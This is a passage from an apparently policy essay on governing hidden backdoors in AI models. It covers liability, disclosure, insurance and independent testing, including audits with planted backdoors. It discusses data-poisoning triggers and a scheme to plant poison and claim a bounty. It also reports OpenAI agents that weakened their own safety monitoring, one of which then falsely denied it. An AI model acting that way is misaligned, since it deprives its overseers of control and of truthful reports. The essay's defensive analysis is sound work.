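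The American laws also leave out most of the supply chain. Illinois places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenues above $500 million (Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026)). The maker of the clinic's app and a stranger who uploads an altered copy of an open-weight model would both be too small. If the app's maker found a backdoor in the language model, none of these incident rules would require it to warn the model's developer, who could then warn everyone else.

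### Who should hear about a defect, and when

A legislator who wants to cover dormant backdoors must first decide what triggers a report. A scanner's flag is a poor choice, because a flagged model in the earlier scanning example had only a 27% chance of containing a backdoor. Illinois's "reasonable belief" standard would work better, since a flag that unreliable wouldn't meet it. The law could instead start the reporting deadline when the developer has reproduced the harmful behaviour, but it would then also need to require developers to investigate flagged models.

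The report should go to an agency before it goes to the public. The agency can check whether other developers used the same poisoned data, and confidentiality limits the harm to the developer. But customers remain at risk while the defect is secret, so the agency should be able to order a warning if the developer cannot repair the model quickly, and should publish the case once the danger has passed.

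Software researchers have long argued about how long to wait for a repair before publishing a flaw. Telang and Wattal mention an industry group's recommendation of 30 days. Waiting makes sense for a closed model, because the developer can repair it centrally and publish afterwards with little risk. Publishing is riskier with ordinary software, because some companies install the repair late or never. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes a study in which attackers exploited flaws faster than defenders repaired them in about nine of 15 months. Open-weight models have a similar problem. The developer can release a clean version but can't recall the copies people have already downloaded, so users need an early warning.

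### Whether to publish the trigger

*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls for a national database of AI incidents and argues that it would need fewer safeguards than one for cyberattacks. The paper's reason is that disclosing an unrepaired software flaw shows attackers how to exploit it, while disclosing that an AI system invented a medical code or approved a fraudulent invoice gives them no comparable help.

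The argument is sound for ordinary mistakes but fails for backdoors. Someone who learns a trigger phrase may only have to type it, whereas exploiting a software flaw usually requires writing a program. Leaving the exact phrase out of a report may not be enough, because part of a trigger often works too. Even a report that gave only the trigger's subject could narrow an attacker's search considerably.

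Deployers, however, may need to know the trigger to protect themselves. If it is a rare phrase, the clinic's software can block any prompt that contains it. If it is the current year, blocking it would make the model almost useless, so the clinic has to switch models. The developer could share the trigger privately with the agency and with deployers that can act on it, and tell the public only which versions are affected and what to do. If thousands of deployers have the trigger, it will probably leak, so private sharing only delays its exposure.

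Developers can use a shared list of poisoned training documents to remove them from their own data, and the person who planted the documents already knows where they are. The list could still help an attacker who wants to copy the method or work out the trigger. To reduce that risk, developers could share digital fingerprints of the documents instead of the text.

CSIS's database could therefore handle ordinary mistakes openly, but it would need a restricted channel for any defect that an outsider can activate and for any report that describes how to get past a faulty safeguard.

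### Safe harbours for developers

A safe harbour can reduce the cost of finding a defect, but its value depends on the liability rule it modifies. In the earlier case where one repair in five fails, a developer liable only for defects it had found spent nothing on looking. If reporting a defect and honestly trying to repair it removed that liability, the developer would spend $2.4 million, the same as with no liability at all.

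A full safe harbour would achieve much less under strict liability. The developer would spend $14.9 million instead of $13.9 million, which would reduce expected harm by only $0.9 million, and people harmed after a failed repair would get no compensation. Protecting the developer only from punitive damages would be better. In the earlier case of tripled damages, this narrower protection would bring the developer's spending back up to $13.9 million, and victims would still receive full compensation.

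Legislators face a similar choice about how much evidence to protect. CSIS wants to keep incident reports out of lawsuits and public-records requests. A victim could still obtain the developer's test logs if the protection covered only the report, but extending it to everything the report mentions would give developers a reason to mention as much as possible.

### Outside researchers, staff and rewards

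Outsiders who look for defects also need protection. In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing researchers or closing the accounts they use to test a closed model. A statutory safe harbour could prevent both for researchers who avoid other people's data, report defects privately and allow time for a repair. It would not give them access to the model's weights, which the published scanners need.

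Only a company's staff know some facts, such as whether it skipped a scan or ignored the result. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can find out what a firm knows, because it can demand documents and testimony under oath. In practice, an agency has to know what to ask for, and a whistleblower can tell it. Illinois's law creates confidential reporting channels and protects employees who raise safety concerns (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Members of the public will also be able to report incidents (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*).

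SB 53 protects employees who report problems only if their work concerns the risk of critical safety incidents and they have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger, or that the company has broken the law. An engineer who reports a backdoor that could garble a few hundred prescriptions may not qualify. If the law doesn't require the company to report such a backdoor, its silence isn't a violation either. Legislators who widen the duty to report should therefore also widen the protection for staff.

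Rewards for reported defects, known as bug bounties, work well when flaws are common and cheap to find, but the hidden defects in the running example are rare and expensive to find. If 2% of models are defective, even a searcher who finds every defect earns an average of only $20,000 per model from a $1 million bounty. At the example's search costs, an outsider would not spend anything on searching unless the bounty exceeded $250 million. Bounties may still persuade people who find a defect by accident, or who search for academic reasons, to report it instead of selling it.

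Bounties also create a risk specific to data poisoning. Since 250 documents can be enough to create a backdoor, someone could plant poisoned documents, wait for the developer to train on them and then claim the reward for finding the backdoor. Whoever runs the bounty programme would have to ask finders how they discovered the trigger, and even honest finders might struggle to prove their account.

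### Learning from near misses

A backdoor that a developer finds before anyone uses it is a near miss. NASA has collected reports of near misses in aviation since 1976 through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which it runs for the Federal Aviation Administration. Pilots and air traffic controllers file tens of thousands of reports a year. NASA removes identifying details, and those who file get limited protection from enforcement.

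CSIS proposes a similar voluntary database at the standards agency NIST, along with compulsory reporting of severe incidents in health care and critical infrastructure. The idea has unusually broad support. CSIS cites a report whose 37 co-authors include people from insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI. Schwarcz and Wolff favour compulsory reporting, although they doubt that insurers can make AI much safer. Insurers want the data so they can set prices.

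The aviation reporting system will be hard to adapt for AI developers. One pilot among hundreds of thousands can stay anonymous, but only a few companies train leading models, and a useful account of a backdoor would often identify the company. A system for developers would therefore have to rely mainly on protection from enforcement to encourage reporting. Anonymity is more realistic for deployers, because thousands of clinics may use the same app. Their reports could also reveal a pattern that no single clinic would notice, such as similar wrong doses in several cities.

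Even a perfect database would miss defects that nobody looked for. It could partly correct for this by recording searches that found nothing, along with the method and the type of model. If ten developers reported 500 thorough searches and five confirmed backdoors, regulators would have their first real estimate of how common detectable backdoors are. Incident reports alone can't provide that estimate because they don't show how many models developers searched.

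### What OpenAI chose to publish

Companies sometimes disclose embarrassing facts voluntarily. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, mostly from May or June (Fortune, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). Four days later, it described two more, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it, and OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

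In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a firm with unfavourable information keeps quiet, so OpenAI's disclosures are some evidence against applying the model too literally. OpenAI may have wanted to shape the story before others told it, or to warn the rest of the industry. But nobody outside the company knows how many cases it left out or how it chose the ones it published. It published most of the incidents several months after they happened, while New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours to report incidents that their laws cover.

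Those laws might not have covered most of the cases. An agent that enters a government website without permission does not necessarily cause death, injury or catastrophe. The agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring come closer to California's category of deception, but OpenAI would have to report them only if they showed a materially greater catastrophic risk, and it would initially make that judgment itself. In this respect, OpenAI's voluntary disclosures probably went further than the law required.

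The cases are still a poor substitute for a duty to report on searches, because they concern what agents did, which someone could notice in logs or on a victim's computer. A customer can't learn from them how thoroughly OpenAI looked for backdoors that have never been triggered.

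## Whether insurance would make developers look harder

Strict liability has little effect on a developer that cannot pay, and a duty to report searches works only if somebody checks the reports. Insurance could help with both problems. An insurer still pays victims when the developer is bankrupt. Because it has to pay for missed defects, it also has a reason to check how well the developer searched. But insurance also creates moral hazard, because it protects the developer from the cost of searching badly.

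### What the premium has to depend on

An insurer can charge more for a riskier model, inspect the developer's work, refuse cover if the developer ignores the insurer's conditions, or leave the developer to pay part of every loss.

Suppose the developer in the running example is strictly liable for the whole $4,500 million that a missed defect costs other people, and buys insurance for all of it at a premium equal to the insurer's expected payout. The developer still bears its own loss of $500 million.

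If the premium doesn't depend on how much the developer searches, the developer spends $3.5 million on searching, as it would with no liability. The insurer then expects to pay $45 million in claims and has to charge that much. If the premium falls by a dollar for every dollar of expected claims the search prevents, the developer spends $15.0 million and the premium drops to $4.5 million.

Pricing doesn't have to be perfect to make a difference:

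| Share of the fall in expected claims that the insurer passes on | What the developer spends ($m) | Chance of finding the defect |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.5 | 50% |
| 20% | 8.6 | 82% |
| 50% | 12.0 | 91% |
| 100% | 15.0 | 95% |

The developer has good reason to let the insurer inspect its work. Its total cost, including the search, the premium and its own losses, is $53.5 million when the premium doesn't depend on detection and $20.0 million when the premium fully reflects it. The developer would therefore save money by convincing the insurer, as long as doing so cost less than $33.5 million.

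Insurance cannot improve on strict liability for a developer rich enough to pay everyone it harms, since that developer would spend $15.0 million on detection without it. The possible gain comes from developers that could not pay in full. An uninsured developer that can lose only $1 billion spends $6.9 million. Full cover raises that to $15.0 million if the premium reflects the developer's detection effort, but cuts it to $3.5 million if it doesn't. Trout argues more generally that insurance reduces harm only where firms already take too little care, and only if the insurer's efforts outweigh the carelessness that insurance encourages.

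### The record of cyber insurance

The closest precedent is cyber insurance, which has been sold since the late 1990s. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that it did little to make clients safer. Insurers began with poor data because companies rarely had to report any attack except a breach of personal data. Most early policies therefore covered only data breaches.

Insurers assessed applicants with long questionnaires. The answers could show that a company used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, but often not whether it had set this up properly. Because insurers could not measure a client's security, most set premiums by revenue or industry. A client that improved its security got little or no discount, as in the first row of the table. Competition also discouraged closer inspection, because brokers and clients preferred insurers that asked for less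 information.

Criminals use ransomware to lock a victim's files and demand payment. In 2019 and 2020, ransomware claims rose far beyond insurers' expectations, and insurers doubled or tripled many clients' premiums. By then, insurers were also routinely reimbursing ransoms, which arguably helped finance the criminals, according to CSIS's account of Schwarcz and Wolff's research.

Insurers also supplied the lawyers who sometimes kept an investigation's findings from being written down. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes a practice in which the lawyers even stop outside investigators from sharing their findings with the client. This reduces the risk of losing a lawsuit, but it also keeps the client from learning about weaknesses it needs to fix.

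Trout reports that insurers have more recently started to scan clients' systems continuously, partly through cloud companies that already hold the information. They have also largely agreed to require multi-factor authentication and software that watches individual computers for signs of attack. Insurers can evidently learn to inspect a client's systems, though it took them about two decades.

Trout also points out that cyber insurance is profitable, but this is weak evidence that it makes clients safer. In 2017, a year with two very large attacks, insurers paid out 32.4% of premiums in claims. By Trout's own standard, anything below 40% suggests that insurers are charging too much. An insurer can profit by charging careful and careless clients the same, as long as the premium covers the average client's claims.

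### Whether AI insurance would do better

Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to help AI companies limit their liability without making their products much safer. Trout's reply is more optimistic. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, but he completed the research before joining, and AIUC did not fund it. He accepts that the market will not work well without government intervention, which narrows the disagreement.

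Schwarcz and Wolff disagree with Trout about how much the lack of data matters. They note that most AI incidents go unreported, that the technology changes quickly, and that a victim may never learn that AI was involved. Trout answers that every new risk starts without data, and that a model is easier to test than a nuclear plant because an insurer can cheaply attack a live system to see how it fails. This is a good answer for ordinary failures, but such tests tend to miss hidden defects. Insurers will not get the missing data from claims either. An insurer that covered ten models a year like the one in the example would see a missed defect about once in ten years if the developers spent $3.5 million each, and about once in a hundred years if they spent $15.0 million.

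On pricing, Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers will have the experts to judge a particular company's AI, or that clients will tolerate a thorough examination. Trout replies that even crude premiums, based on a company's size and sector, are useful because they make risky activity more expensive. A flat premium of $45 million would stop a developer from releasing a model it expected to earn only $40 million, but it would not make the developer search the models it did release. With this reply, Trout largely concedes the argument about detection.

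A better reply is that the insurer could base the premium on the same details of the search that a careful buyer would ask for, without finding the defect itself. It would need access to the developer's records and probably to the weights, and it could make that access a condition of cover.

Schwarcz and Wolff also argue that nobody knows which AI safeguards work, so insurers may require the wrong ones. Trout points to the handful of measures that cyber insurers eventually agreed on. An insurer could already ask for a weight comparison on every fine-tuned model because it costs so little, but no equally cheap and proven test exists for models trained from scratch.

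Both sides recognise the problem with lawyers. Trout proposes combining transparency rules with strict liability for catastrophes, so that insurers have less to gain from hiding evidence of carelessness. He also warns that under negligence rules, a dominant insurer may want to keep the industry's standards low, because courts judge its clients by those standards.

The sharpest disagreement is over catastrophes. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to avoid large policies when one incident could cause more damage than they can cover. Trout thinks insurers who do cover such losses try hardest to prevent them, because a single claim could ruin the insurer. The pollution studies he cites partly support him. Insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes made firms more careless, while insurance against disasters such as leaking underground tanks seems to have made them safer.

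Schwarcz and Wolff are probably right about what insurers will do if left alone. Trout's argument depends on making insurers accept a large share of the risk, and his best example is an industry where the government did that.

### Nuclear power

American utilities refused to build commercial nuclear plants without affordable insurance, which insurers would not offer. In 1957, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which required operators to carry insurance, clarified who was liable and committed government money to cover the largest losses. Insurers formed a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers. According to Trout, it employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adds a surcharge for those that perform poorly. Its ratings correlate with the federal regulator's reports, so its premiums seem to reflect real differences between plants.

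The insurers also estimated the frequency of accidents surprisingly well. A 1981 study calculated that their premiums implied one serious accident in every 400 years of a reactor's operation, while a government report from the 1970s had estimated one in every 20,000. A 1992 review of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate. Some of the fiftyfold difference may have been caution, because a premium also has to cover profit and uncertainty, but that caution was useful given how low the government's estimate was.

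Trout gives insurers some of the credit for a more than tenfold fall in critical safety incidents at American nuclear plants. The federal regulator and the industry's own inspection body were pressing for the same improvements, so it is hard to say how much insurance contributed. Nuclear plants are also easier to supervise than AI models. CSIS notes that the roughly one hundred commercial reactors are all in known places and under one regulator, while companies have built the leading AI models into millions of business processes.

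Insurers can also miss a risk entirely. Before the September 11 attacks, they included terrorism in standard commercial policies at no extra charge, and the attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Trout finds that insurers usually price a risk reasonably well once they know it exists, even with little data, but fail badly when they haven't thought of it. They do at least list backdoors as a risk now.

### The market in 2026

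Many American insurers use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO). Since January 2026, ISO has offered three optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI. One excludes injury, property damage and claims such as libel from general liability policies, another excludes only the libel-type claims, and the third excludes injury and damage caused by a company's products (Jergler 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). If the maker of the clinic's app had the third clause in its policy, the policy would not pay for harm caused by the patient's wrong dose.

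More than 60 insurers have filed to use AI exclusions, and CSIS cites a report that state regulators approved over 80% of the requests. Some exclusions are very broad. One from the insurer W.R. Berkley applies to any "actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant could lose its cover just because the complaint mentions AI. Insurers may not use every exclusion that is approved, and AIG, for example, says it has no current plans to apply its own. But *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported in November that exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional policies, and that most businesses had not checked theirs.

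A few specialists do sell AI cover, with limits of $25 million to $50 million per client. The largest developers can buy more, but not enough. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million, which would pay for about 7% of the $4.5 billion that falls on others in the example. Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that the company has warned investors that losses from a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover.

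AIUC sells up to $50 million of cover to companies that meet AIUC-1, its own standard for the safety and reliability of AI agents, and outside evaluators retest them every quarter. This is better than a privacy seal in one respect, because an insurer that certifies a bad product may have to pay for the damage. But $50 million is about 1% of the harm to others in the example. If the developer raised its spending from $3.5 million to $15.0 million, the insurer's expected claims would fall by $0.45 million, so the insurer could not justify spending much on inspections.

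Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that fears about whether AI can be insured will prove "exaggerated or unwarranted". Older policies already cover some AI liability without mentioning it (*silent cover*), and they expect dedicated policies to grow as cyber insurance did, into a business worth $16.6 billion in the United States alone. They may well be right, and specialist policies are already appearing without government help. But cyber insurance did little to improve security as it grew, so similar growth in AI insurance would compensate more victims without necessarily making developers search harder for defects.

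The exclusions also don't necessarily reduce detection, because a developer that is liable for all the losses and can pay for them will search for defects more without insurance than with a carelessly priced policy. The exclusions do more harm to businesses such as the clinic and the app's maker, which cannot search the model themselves and may now have to bear the losses.

### Where hidden defects fall in the cover on offer

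Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 threats with 26 insurance products, older types of policy and exclusions, as advertised or filed by May 2026. Three of their threats are relevant to hidden defects:

- **Data poisoning.** Eight of the 26 claim to cover it. The best-covered threats have nine.
- **A compromised foundation model**, meaning a general model that other products are built on. Four claim to cover it, two are unclear and two exclude it.
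- **One model's failure hitting many insured firms at once.** None claims to cover it. A single firm's policy might pay that firm's own claim, but no product covers the combined losses of the insurers.

For these counts, Leung and colleagues treated a threat as covered if a public product page named it, and they say that a study of the actual contract wording would find much less cover. Conditions can greatly limit cover. For example, CSIS reports that AXA XL's cover for data poisoning applies only to companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, which leaves out a clinic using another company's model.

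The coverage insurers advertise is also a poor guide to what goes wrong. Seven products claim to cover model drift, in which a model becomes less accurate as the world changes, but a companion study of 3,054 publicly documented incidents found none that involved it. Only three products claim to cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Public records may miss drift because a gradual loss of accuracy seldom makes the news, and they would miss a successful backdoor for the same reason.

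### One defect and a thousand claims

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose one insurer covers all 1,000 customers of the developer that spends $3.5 million on its search. Each customer has a 1% chance of losing $1.5 million. If the failures were independent, like house fires in different towns, the insurer would expect ten claims totaling $15 million, and would have a more than 99% chance of paying no more than $30 million.

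But the customers all use the same model, so they share the same defect. There is a 99% chance that nobody claims and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do, for a total of $1,500 million. The insurer still pays $15 million on average, but it now needs fifty times as much money available as before. If investors want a return of 8% a year on that money, the insurer has to pay them $120 million a year, eight times the expected claims.

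This may explain why AI cover is so expensive. Insurers told Trout they might charge 6% to 10% of the policy limit to cover AI catastrophes, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for a typical cyber policy. They might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover on those terms, but probably not much more than $500 million.

Cyber insurance has a milder version of the same problem, since many companies depend on the same operating systems and cloud providers. CSIS mentions the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which one software company's failure disrupted businesses around the world. How many customers a backdoor harms at once depends largely on its trigger. If the trigger is a date, every copy of the model misbehaves on the same day. If it is a secret phrase, an attacker has to reach each customer separately, and the developer of a closed model may be able to repair it before most of them are harmed.

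Correlation also gives insurers a reason to search. Each of the 1,000 customers has too little at stake to look for defects, but an insurer that covers all of them has $1,500 million at stake, enough to justify a $9.0 million search. Trout makes a similar point about fire insurers, which gain more than any single homeowner from making a whole neighbourhood safer. But if ten insurers split the customers equally, each would have only $150 million at stake and none would search. Competition between insurers can therefore reduce detection, especially since a rival can undercut the insurer that paid for the search.

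### How much cover a law should require

A legislator could require developers to carry insurance. The table shows what this does to a developer that is strictly liable but can lose no more than $1,000 million:

| Cover required ($m) | Share of the harm to others | Spending if the premium fully reflects detection ($m) | Spending if it ignores detection ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 6.9 | 6.9 |
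| 50 | 1% | 7.2 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 2% | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| 2,000 | 44% | 12.4 | 6.9 |
| 4,500 | 100% | 15.0 | 3.5 |

Requiring complete cover is the best option if the insurer can judge how well the developer has searched for defects, but the worst if it can't. Requiring $2 billion of cover is safer because a missed defect would still bankrupt the developer, so the developer keeps its original reason to search.

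Trout argues against a broad mandate that would require many developers and deployers to carry about $100 million of insurance for all kinds of harm. He expects insurers to enter such a market cheaply, exclude catastrophes and wait to learn from claims what to charge. With hidden defects, they could wait decades. The largest companies would also use a *captive*, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, so no outsider would be in a position to check their search for defects. A broad mandate could still help compensate patients and other victims of small accidents, but it is a poor way to increase detection.

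He prefers a narrow mandate that would require the few developers of the most advanced models to carry about $2 billion or more in cover for named catastrophes. The policies could not come from captive insurers or exclude threats such as the failure of critical infrastructure. In the example, this would raise the chance of finding the defect from 75% to 92% if the premium fully reflected detection. A garbled prescription would not count as a catastrophe, but a search for dangerous backdoors would probably find some less dangerous ones too.

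Insurers are unlikely to offer that much cover voluntarily, so Trout wants developers to form a *mutual*, an insurer owned by its policyholders. If five developers shared a $2 billion claim equally, the four that had not caused it would pay $1.6 billion between them. Developers would therefore have a strong reason to inspect one another, and they would have the expertise to do it. According to the studies Trout cites, mutuals have the best record of reducing losses. A US statute also exempts insurers from much of antitrust law, so a mutual may be a safer way to agree on detection standards than the informal cooperation that has already led to a lawsuit.

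The weakness of this plan is that all five owners are in the same race. Trout points out that no single member would control the board, but the members could agree to go easy on one another and hope that nothing happens. A mutual with only five members also spreads the risk very little. The alternative is a joint underwriting association, in which the government requires insurers to cover the risk jointly. Premiums would be higher, but the inspectors would be more independent. A legislator who wants a mutual should have this option ready, because the threat of it would give developers a reason to make the mutual work.

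Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, a group that includes employees of insurers, OpenAI and Anthropic, are more hopeful about the market. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), they argue that dedicated AI policies with limits in the billions are achievable by 2030 if the industry coordinates. They still expect catastrophes to require special arrangements, such as a developers' mutual, government support or catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a defined event occurs. Leung and colleagues note that nobody has agreed on an event that could trigger such a bond for AI.

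### A government backstop

Governments have often agreed to pay the largest losses when private insurers would not. After the 2001 attacks, the United States created a terrorism insurance programme in which insurers must offer cover and pay a deductible, and the government pays most of the losses above a threshold. CSIS prefers the layered system used for nuclear power. In the AI version it describes, private insurance would pay roughly the first $500 million, an industry fund would pay the next tens of billions, and the government would pay only for losses beyond that.

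In the example, private insurance would pay $500 million of the $4,500 million harm to others and the industry fund would pay the other $4,000 million, leaving nothing for the government to pay. If ten developers contributed equally to the fund, the one that missed the defect would pay only $400 million of the fund's share. It would spend $8.6 million on detection, even if its private premium fully reflected how well it searched. Its spending would rise to $15.0 million only if the fund also charged each developer according to how well it searches. The design of the fund therefore matters more for detection than the government's promise.

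That promise could still make developers and insurers care less about the largest losses if the government offers it too cheaply. CSIS proposes preparing a backstop but delaying it until there is enough incident data to decide how large it should be. The law would also have to define which events qualify. A date-triggered failure in thousands of businesses would be fairly easy to recognise, but thousands of slightly wrong doses would be harder to notice, and proving that they had a common cause could take years.

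A cheaper first step would be to copy an exercise from the terrorism programme. Once a year, the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail, and most insurers in the market must estimate what it would cost them. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose a similar exercise for AI, and put the terrorism programme's spending at $4 million to $7 million a year. The Treasury could ask insurers what would happen if a backdoor in the most widely used model activated everywhere on the same morning. Many insurers don't currently know which of their clients use that model, and would have to find out to answer. They would not learn how likely such a backdoor is, but an insurer that discovered it had $1.5 billion of exposure to one model would have a good reason to ask how well the developer had searched it.

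## Independent testing and shared detection tools

Liability, disclosure duties and insurance are all meant to give developers a reason to look for hidden defects. A government can also require the search, or pay for better tools so that each search finds more.

### Testing before approval

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a developer and a regulator that disagree about how dangerous a new AI system is. The developer can release the system to everyone immediately or start with a limited group of users (*beta testing*). The larger the group, the better the chance of learning how much the system harms other people. After the trial, the developer releases the system to everyone or withdraws it.

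Suppose each user gains $100 from a system, all of which the developer collects as the price. There is a 15% chance that the system is dangerous, in which case each user causes $1,000 of harm to others. The expected harm of $150 per user exceeds the $100 gain, so society would want a trial first, but a developer that pays for none of the harm skips it.

Making the developer pay for harm works only if the developer shares society's estimate of the risk and can afford to pay. A developer that puts the chance of danger at 5% expects to pay $50 per user, so it releases the system. If it accepts society's estimate of 15% but can't pay out more than its revenue, it expects to pay only $15 and still releases the system. The regulator could instead tax the expected harm in advance, but it would need to know what the developer believes to set the right tax, and the developer could lower its tax by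 pretending to think the danger is more likely than it does.

If the regulator sets the size of the trial and then decides whether to approve a full release, it doesn't need to know what the developer believes or owns. In the model, this policy gives society the best possible result, even when developers have limited liability.

That conclusion is new. In the original version, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found that testing and approval were not enough, and favoured required testing combined with liability. They assumed that a trial reveals the harm exactly. If a trial showed that a system was dangerous, the developer would lose all its revenue to damages after a release, so it would have nothing to gain from releasing the system, even with limited liability. The regulator would therefore have to require the trial but could leave the release decision to the developer.

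In the 2026 version, the trial leaves some doubt about whether the system is dangerous. If the chance of danger is still 12% after the trial, the expected harm is $120 per user, and withdrawing the system would be better for society. But a developer that can lose only its revenue expects to pay $12 per user, so it would release the system. The regulator therefore needs the power to refuse the release.

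The 2026 version also leaves out the developer's choice of how novel a system to build. In the 2023 version and in Guerreiro and colleagues' revision of September 2024, which include that choice, approval alone leaves the developer with a reason to build something too risky. The 2026 version is good evidence for giving a regulator the power to refuse a release, but it doesn't show that approval makes liability unnecessary.

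A limited release is also a poor test for hidden defects, because a backdoor triggered by a date or a secret phrase can stay inactive however many people take part. Guerreiro and colleagues mention *red-teaming*, in which experts deliberately probe a system for weaknesses, but leave it out to keep their model simple. Approval would have to depend on this kind of deliberate probing to address hidden defects.

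The argument about optimism also applies to the running example. A developer that is strictly liable for all the harm, but thinks the chance of a defect is 0.5% instead of 2%, spends $8.0 million on detection and finds the defect 80% of the time. If its losses are also capped at $1,000 million, it spends nothing. A rule requiring a $15.0 million search would raise the chance of finding the defect to 95% in both cases, if the search is genuine.

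### When a weak standard makes products less safe

A safety requirement can backfire if it falls on the wrong firm. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies a company that makes a general model and a specialist that adapts it. The model maker first decides how much to invest in performance and safety. The specialist then adds its own investment and sells the product, and the two share the revenue.

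A simple version of this game, with invented numbers, covers only safety. Each unit of safety in the finished product brings in $4 million, which the two firms split equally. A firm that adds *s* units pays *s*² million dollars. With no rule, each firm adds one unit, because beyond that point more safety would cost it more than its half of the added revenue.

| Minimum safety required | Model maker adds | Specialist adds | Total safety | Model maker's profit ($m) | Specialist's profit ($m) |
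|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1.8 in the finished product | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 from the model maker | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 from the model maker and 4 in the finished product | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

In the second row, the model maker contributes nothing because it knows the law will force the specialist to reach 1.8 units. Total safety is lower than with no rule. Any requirement between 1.5 and 2 units has this effect, and a lower requirement changes nothing. Laufer and colleagues prove that such a range exists in a broad class of games. They also prove that a requirement on the model maker alone does not backfire.

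Both firms earn more in the last row than with no rule. Each wanted the other to invest more, and the two requirements ensure that both do.

These results come from a theory that assumes customers pay more for safety. Since buyers can't see how thoroughly a developer has looked for hidden defects, developers may be making less voluntary effort for a weak rule to displace. But the theory also assumes that the specialist can make up for what the model maker leaves out, and the maker of the clinic's app can't scan the weights of a closed model. A law that required scans only from the firms closest to the patient could therefore do worse than the second row suggests, so the duty should start with whoever holds the weights.

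### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A required search for hidden defects does little good if the person checking it depends on the developer for work. The best evidence on how to prevent this comes from factories.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting factories must submit an audit every year. The factory chooses and pays an audit firm, which visits three times, measures the pollution and reports to the state regulator. As safeguards, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years and limited each team to 15 factories a year and each firm to three consecutive years at the same factory. Even so, a factory could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, often less than the cost of taking the measurements.

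Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 factories. According to 3ie, an organisation that helped fund the research, 233 of them entered a new system:

- Each factory had to use an auditor assigned at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
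- Each reading had a 20% chance that an independent agency would repeat it, without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, often by a small margin. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to file such a reading. Some auditors worked in both systems at the same time and were more honest in the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring better people.

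The factories also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest sites. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, so these had the most to lose from an honest report. An honest audit of an AI model would likewise change little unless someone acts on it.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered most. They have weaker, non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. The older safeguards, licensing and rotation, had not kept auditors honest while factories still chose and paid them. A law that requires audits of AI developers, as the one in Illinois does, should therefore also specify who picks the auditors and where their pay comes from. Developers could pay into a common fund that an agency uses to hire the testers.

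### Checking the testers

Checking a tester's work is harder for hidden defects than for pollution. An agency that remeasures a chimney's emissions soon after an audit learns roughly what the auditor should have found. If a second tester agrees with the first that a model has no backdoor, both may have missed one or not looked for it.

Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical solution, in which the person in charge secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. They didn't need it, because pollution varies by itself. An agency could check AI testers this way by giving them several copies of a model, some with planted backdoors, without saying which. All the copies would need some harmless extra training, or the tester could spot the altered ones by comparing weights.

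Planting five defects would help distinguish good testers from poor ones. A tester who finds 95% of such defects has a 77% chance of finding all five, while one who finds half of them has a 3% chance. The agency could base bonuses on these results, but it would also have to deduct for false alarms, because otherwise testers would flag everything.

Planting defects measures testers' skill only at finding similar defects, so the agency would have to keep inventing new kinds. Random assignment requires enough qualified testers, and few people outside the leading companies have worked on models as large as theirs. Until there are more qualified testers, central payment and planted defects are probably more practical than random assignment.

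### What testers need to see

In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue that tests that only send text to a model are inadequate for national security because they are unlikely to uncover even basic backdoors. They want examiners to have the weights and, where possible, the training data. They also want developers to run automated checks on every model version saved during training and keep signed records of each version. With those records, an outside tester could compare a suspect model with an earlier version, as the cheapest scanners require.

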